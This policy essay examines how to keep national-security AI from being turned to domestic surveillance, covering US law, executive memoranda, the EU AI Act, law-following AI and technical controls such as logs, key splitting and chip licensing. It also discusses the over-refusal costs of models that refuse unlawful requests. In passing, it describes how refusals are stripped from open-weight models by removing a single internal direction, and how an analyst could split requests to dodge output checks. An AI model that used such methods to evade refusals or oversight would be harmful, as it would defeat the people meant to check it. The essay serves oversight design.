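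Suppose an intelligence agency approves an AI model for tracing foreign arms smugglers. The approval has to state that purpose precisely enough to show when a use falls outside it, and someone other than the model's users has to approve any change to it. There should also be a barrier to new uses, such as leaving the model unconnected to tax records. The system has to record what people ask it to do, an outsider has to read the record, and misuse has to carry a penalty. A safeguard that lacks one of these parts can still do some good, but a stated purpose alone did little to restrain the FBI's searches for information about Americans.

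### The Posse Comitatus Act

The oldest American rule of this kind, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, makes it a crime to use the Army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. (A posse comitatus was the group of men a sheriff could summon to help him.) The Act now protects civil liberties, but Southern Democrats wanted it in order to stop federal troops from protecting Black voters, as they had done after the Civil War. Congress later added the other armed services, though it did not name the Navy and the Marine Corps until 2021.

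Violating the 1878 Act carries a penalty of up to two years in prison. But federal prosecutors, who answer to the president, would have to bring the case, and nobody appears ever to have been convicted. The Act also has large exceptions. The Insurrection Act lets the president send troops to enforce the law during a rebellion, or when he considers that unlawful resistance has made ordinary enforcement impracticable. Governors can use their own National Guard as police, because the 1878 Act covers the Guard only when the president has taken command of it. Congress also adds narrower exceptions from time to time. For example, the House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would modify the power of Army counterintelligence agents to execute warrants and make arrests.

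In 2025 Donald Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities, by Just Security's count. In September, after a trial, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the deployment in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act. Troops there had set up perimeters and traffic blockades around immigration raids. Their training materials listed tasks such as traffic control and crowd control as forbidden, but their superiors had told them that a constitutional exception allowed some of these. Breyer found no such exception. An appeals court put his order on hold within days.

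That December, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to let the president deploy the Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued. He had relied on a statute that lets him take command of the Guard when he cannot execute the laws with "the regular forces". The Court thought this phrase probably meant the regular military, not civilian officers such as ICE agents. On that reading, the president can use the statute only where soldiers could lawfully enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act rarely allows. He then withdrew the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Troops stayed in Washington, where the president commands the local Guard directly and an appeals court had suspended a ruling against the deployment.

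The Act therefore had some effect without any prosecution, because the soldiers were visible and state governments could sue. Surveillance is unlikely to be visible, and states are unlikely to be able to sue over it. Courts have mostly applied the Act only when soldiers take a direct part in police work. In 1973 the military gave advice, armoured vehicles and aerial photographs to the federal officers besieging Native American activists at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, and judges in the later trials disagreed about whether this was illegal. Since 1981 a statute has expressly let the military give police any relevant information it collects in the normal course of its operations. The Act would almost certainly cover an Army robot that arrested a demonstrator, but probably not the Army's use of a model to identify people for the FBI to arrest.

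### The "wall" between intelligence and prosecution

Until 2001, courts and the Justice Department generally read FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, as allowing a wiretap only if its primary purpose was foreign intelligence. If prosecutors were directing the wiretap, a defendant could argue that the government had used FISA's looser rules to avoid getting an ordinary warrant. So in 1995 the department adopted rules, known as "the wall," that limited how FBI intelligence agents could share FISA material with prosecutors and put one of its own offices in charge of that sharing.

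This safeguard had nearly every part that purpose limitation needs, including an outside checker, the surveillance court. In September 2000, the government admitted to the court that about 75 applications contained errors, some of them about whether agents had kept the two kinds of investigation separate. The court then barred one FBI agent from submitting applications.

The wall also hindered legitimate investigations. In late August 2001, an FBI analyst learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect, was in the United States. An agent in New York investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole wanted to join the search, but the analyst told him he couldn't because he was working on a criminal case and the information came from intelligence. Two weeks later, al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

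The 9/11 Commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have looked for al-Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had approved passing its information to the agent. The CIA had known since early 2000 that al-Mihdhar had an American visa, and its failure to make sure the FBI knew had little to do with the wall. Staff seem to have treated the wall as stricter than it was, which is understandable when the rules were complicated and the court had just punished an agent for getting them wrong. A new barrier would need simpler rules and a lawyer who can answer questions within the hour.

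Congress, the Justice Department and a court removed the wall between intelligence agents and prosecutors in just over a year. In October 2001 the Patriot Act let intelligence agents consult prosecutors and required foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of FISA surveillance, rather than "the purpose". In March 2002 new Justice Department procedures allowed prosecutors to advise on that surveillance. The surveillance court tried to keep part of the separation, but that November a special appeals court, hearing its first case, overruled it. The appeals court held that FISA had never required the wall, which had been built over years and depended on how officials read a few words in the statute.

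### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

The main American rules for AI in national security have come from presidents, who can replace them without a vote. In October 2024 Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and a framework issued with it banned some uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The word "solely" left a gap, since an official could usually name a second reason for tracking a protester. Other risky uses required testing and risk assessments. But the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) points out that agencies could waive safeguards that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Just Security notes that nearly all the oversight was internal.

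On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying privacy law. The word "unauthorized" adds little protection, because the people who might want the surveillance can also authorise it. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service.

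Parts of NSPM-11 work against purpose limitation. It tells agencies to share AI they have built or customised across the "national security enterprise", so that it can support several missions where possible. It also orders intelligence and defence officials to start exchanges of data and models within 120 days. The enterprise includes any agency with a national security role, and the memorandum is addressed to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security as well as the Pentagon. Sharing is a sensible way to avoid paying for the same work twice. But if the Army tuned a model on intercepted foreign messages, a domestic agency might get it through a channel meant to make sharing easy, without anybody having to ask whether the new use was acceptable.

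The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, were due to give the details in a governance policy by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which sets out how the committee works, makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for national security systems, so the NSA probably had a large say in writing a policy that would restrict it. The government does not appear to have published the policy. A classified version could still bind officials, but outsiders would not know what it allowed.

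### Directive 3000.09 and the defence bill

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a person can meet this standard by assessing an area and deciding to send in a weapon that then operates on its own.

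Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in unclassified form. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

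The directive names its approvers and requires some outside checking, but its purpose is to make weapons reliable and keep people responsible for them, not to reserve them for use abroad. It also covers only weapons, so it wouldn't apply to a language model that maps protesters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring much more AI under review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update, at a time when people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

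NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Like the governance policy, the new version does not appear to be public. The defence secretary can change the directive at any time, which is one reason some members of Congress want to put its main rules into law.

The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would tie AI to an approved purpose through controls on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would require operators to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the system to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Enforcement is the weak point, because the Pentagon office that would test these systems has lost half its staff, according to the Brennan Center,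 and this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

The clause most relevant to domestic use would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang finds the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. A ban this broad would also need exceptions, for example to let the military look for a foreign spy on an American base, and how many people it protected would depend on those exceptions. One of the rival bills, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), puts "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" in the same high-consequence category as nuclear command and lethal targeting.

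The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy with procedures for identifying who authorised, supervised and ended each use of force. It would also require guidelines for AI that influences decisions about force, including the choice of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Congress had not finished the bill in early December. If the Senate's clauses become law, a future president could not revoke them by memorandum, just as Trump could not revoke the limits on surplus police equipment that Congress had put into law.

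### The EU's national-security exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts police use of AI more than American law does. For example, it bans AI systems that use only a personality profile to predict whether someone will commit a crime. But it does not apply to AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Under the Act's preamble, anyone who uses a military system for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily, must make sure it complies with the Act. A French police force that borrowed an army model would therefore have to meet the same standards as one that bought a model commercially. No American law so clearly imposes requirements when a military system is used for domestic policing or security.

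But the trigger depends on the declared purpose, which governments usually declare themselves. A government could call its monitoring of climate protesters a national security matter and argue that the Act did not apply. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that governments cannot escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security when they order phone companies to keep customers' data. But that ruling concerned duties imposed on private companies, so it offers less protection when an intelligence service runs its own model on messages it intercepted itself.

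### Refusals trained into the model

Technical controls might work even on uses of AI that courts and legislators cannot see. The most ambitious is law-following AI, which designers train to refuse unlawful actions even when its user orders them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for it in *Law-Following AI*. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that loyally obey their user and break the law whenever this helps him, without the fear of prison that might stop a human assistant. Their proposal would in effect give AI systems a duty that soldiers and officials already have, to refuse unlawful orders.

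Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists some open questions about law-following AI, including which laws an agent should have to follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one. A law-following model would also have the same gaps as the law. If agencies may legally search location records they have bought, the model would help them do it.

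The main drawback of having a model refuse unlawful requests is that it will also refuse some lawful ones. In a hypothetical example, an agency sends a model a million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is unlawful. If the model refused every unlawful request and 0.5 percent of the lawful ones, it would correctly refuse 100 requests a day and wrongly refuse about 5,000. Staff would see 50 mistakes for every correct refusal and would soon ask for a version that doesn't refuse. A design with fewer wrong refusals would have the model refuse only in extreme cases, such as an order to attack parliament, and send doubtful requests to a lawyer.

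The rule in Anthropic's constitution against helping anyone seize power illegitimately is narrower than a general duty to follow the law. Under it, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Such a rule would interfere less with ordinary work, but it could still hinder an analyst who wants to know how a foreign general might carry out a coup. It would also probably miss gradual steps, because a request for a list of protest organisers doesn't look like a seizure of power.

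Both kinds of refusal work on a classified network because they are part of the model. The developer can remove them before delivery, and so can anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and enough skill to retrain it. NSPM-11 also says that no company may have the power to prevent the government from using a system that the government depends on. This rule could still allow law-following AI, but only if the government wanted the refusals, since a refusal that the government itself ordered is not a power held by the company. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective".

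### Location limits, approvals, logs and separate models

Other controls do not depend on the model's judgement. Geofencing makes a machine stop working outside an approved area or inside a forbidden one. Forethought suggests using it to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. But the army's own technicians could switch off the geofence with a software update, and jamming can prevent a weapon from determining its location. Geofencing would also hinder legitimate uses at home, such as shooting down hostile drones over an American base.

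For software, a location limit would have to apply to the chips that run it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips whose location can be verified. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. This could help catch smuggled chips, but it is nearly useless against domestic surveillance, because the same computer in Maryland can read messages from Istanbul and from Ohio.

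O'Gara and colleagues also describe chips that stop working without a valid licence. In principle, a court could issue a 90-day licence and decline to renew it if the agency misused the system. This would work even on a network with no outside connection. But the chip could not detect whom a model was analysing, so letting the licence lapse would stop proper and improper work alike. The designers would also have to prevent a government from tampering with chips in its own building, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem. Under NSPM-11, the supplier could not hold the power to shut the chips off.

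An agency can also require several people to approve a dangerous action. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting a key into, for example, five pieces, so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. A computer picks a curve y = k + ax + bx², where k is the key and a and b are random, and gives each holder a different point on it. Three points are enough to determine the curve and therefore k, while two leave every value of k possible.

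Requiring approval from key holders works on a classified network if the holders have clearance. Approval causes delay, so there would have to be an emergency procedure, with a review afterwards to discourage routine use. The protection depends on who the holders are. If all five are officers whom the president can dismiss, they may stop a rogue colonel but not the president. A judge and an inspector chosen by Congress would be harder to replace, although whoever runs the computers might still be able to issue a new key.

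Logs must be protected from the people whose actions they record. Tamper-evident logs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. The system computes the code for each entry from that entry and the previous code: h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n). If an official later rewrites entry 500, the codes for that entry and every later one change, so an outsider who already has last night's code can see that someone altered the record.

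The code does not reveal the log's entries, so an agency can send it to a court every hour without exposing secrets. Storing the log is also cheap. In the earlier example of reading 100,000 people's messages, the model's input and output would total about 250 gigabytes of text a year, which fits on a laptop. But the codes cannot reveal requests that never entered the log. Every request therefore has to pass through a gateway that logs it, and an administrator who bypassed the gateway could use the model without leaving a record. The log would also be very valuable to a foreign spy, and reading it takes time and people with security clearances.

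Forethought proposes making these logs federal records, so that destroying them would be illegal, and having software flag suspicious uses to the surveillance court or congressional committees. Companies are badly placed to do this because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

The last option is to use separate models for separate tasks, each with its own users and databases. A separate copy achieves little without those limits, since a model that can map an arms network in Yemen can also map a church group in Ohio. The method suits classified networks, which already divide information this way. But an administrator can remove the separation by connecting another database, and the exchanges under NSPM-11 are meant to make that easier. Separation also has the drawback people blamed on the wall, which is that nobody sees a threat that is partly abroad and partly at home.

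### A foreign-analysis model and a protest network

Suppose an analyst is using the model for tracing arms smugglers. A member of a German group that the State Department has designated as terrorist emails an organiser in Chicago about a demonstration against immigration raids. A supervisor wants to know who is behind the protests, so the analyst types, "Map this group's network, including contacts in the United States, and rank people by influence." The model returns the names of 12 foreigners abroad and 228 Americans.

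| Control | Would it notice? |
|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Probably not, because the request names a foreign terrorist group and uses data the agency holds lawfully |
| Rule against seizures of power | Almost certainly not |
| Location limit | No, because the computer has not moved |
| Approval by several people | Only if the analyst declares a new purpose |
| Tamper-evident log | It records the request, but nobody knows until someone reads it |
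| Separate databases | Yes, if the model needs domestic records and someone must approve the connection |

Most of these controls fail because they rely on the analyst's description of the purpose. It would be better to check the results. If requests about arms smugglers usually return about 5 percent Americans and one request returns 95 percent, software can hold back the list until someone outside the team has reviewed it. The software would also have to add up results across requests on the same subject, because the analyst could try to avoid the check by making 40 small requests.

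Some alarms would be false. If foreign hackers attacked a chain of American hospitals, a list of their victims would also be almost entirely American, and the FBI would want it immediately. A fast procedure for warning victims would solve most of that problem. Who receives the alarm matters more. If the head of the agency ordered the map, alerting the agency's own lawyers may achieve nothing. Sending the alarm to the surveillance court would at least inform someone the head cannot dismiss.

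The legal safeguards would offer little more protection in this case. No soldier has arrested anyone, so the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply. NSPM-11 forbids only surveillance that is unlawful or unauthorised, and the agency's head has authorised this surveillance. The Senate's ban on profiling individuals in the United States might make the map illegal, unless the final bill exempts people with foreign contacts.

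### Open-weight models

All the controls that depend on the model itself are also limited, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without a supplier's consent or knowledge. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt open-source as well as commercial AI, and Reflection AI, which set out to build open models, already has a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. However, the defence act for 2026 bars agencies from using some foreign products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

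Refusals are easy to remove from a model whose weights are available. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models. They compared each model's average internal activity on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and when they removed that direction, the model mostly stopped refusing while its other abilities hardly changed. Newer models may be harder to alter this way, but an agency with skilled staff could also retrain one to stop refusing.

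Developers can leave some dangerous knowledge out of the training data, such as how to make a virus more infectious. This would not help against surveillance, because reading emails and noticing who knows whom are ordinary skills that any useful language model needs. An agency also does not need the best model, since a cheap one can do most of the reading.

Open weights also help with oversight. A court's experts or a congressional committee can test the exact model an agency uses without asking a company for access, and no company can secretly change that model afterwards.

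Even an agency with its own unrestricted model needs records of people's messages or movements to map a protest network, so the controls that still work are those on the databases holding these records. Such controls set who may connect a model to a database, how many Americans' records a query may return, and who outside the agency reads the log. They are possible for intercepted communications, which sit in a few large systems. They are much harder to apply to location records from a broker, because any office with a budget can buy its own copy.
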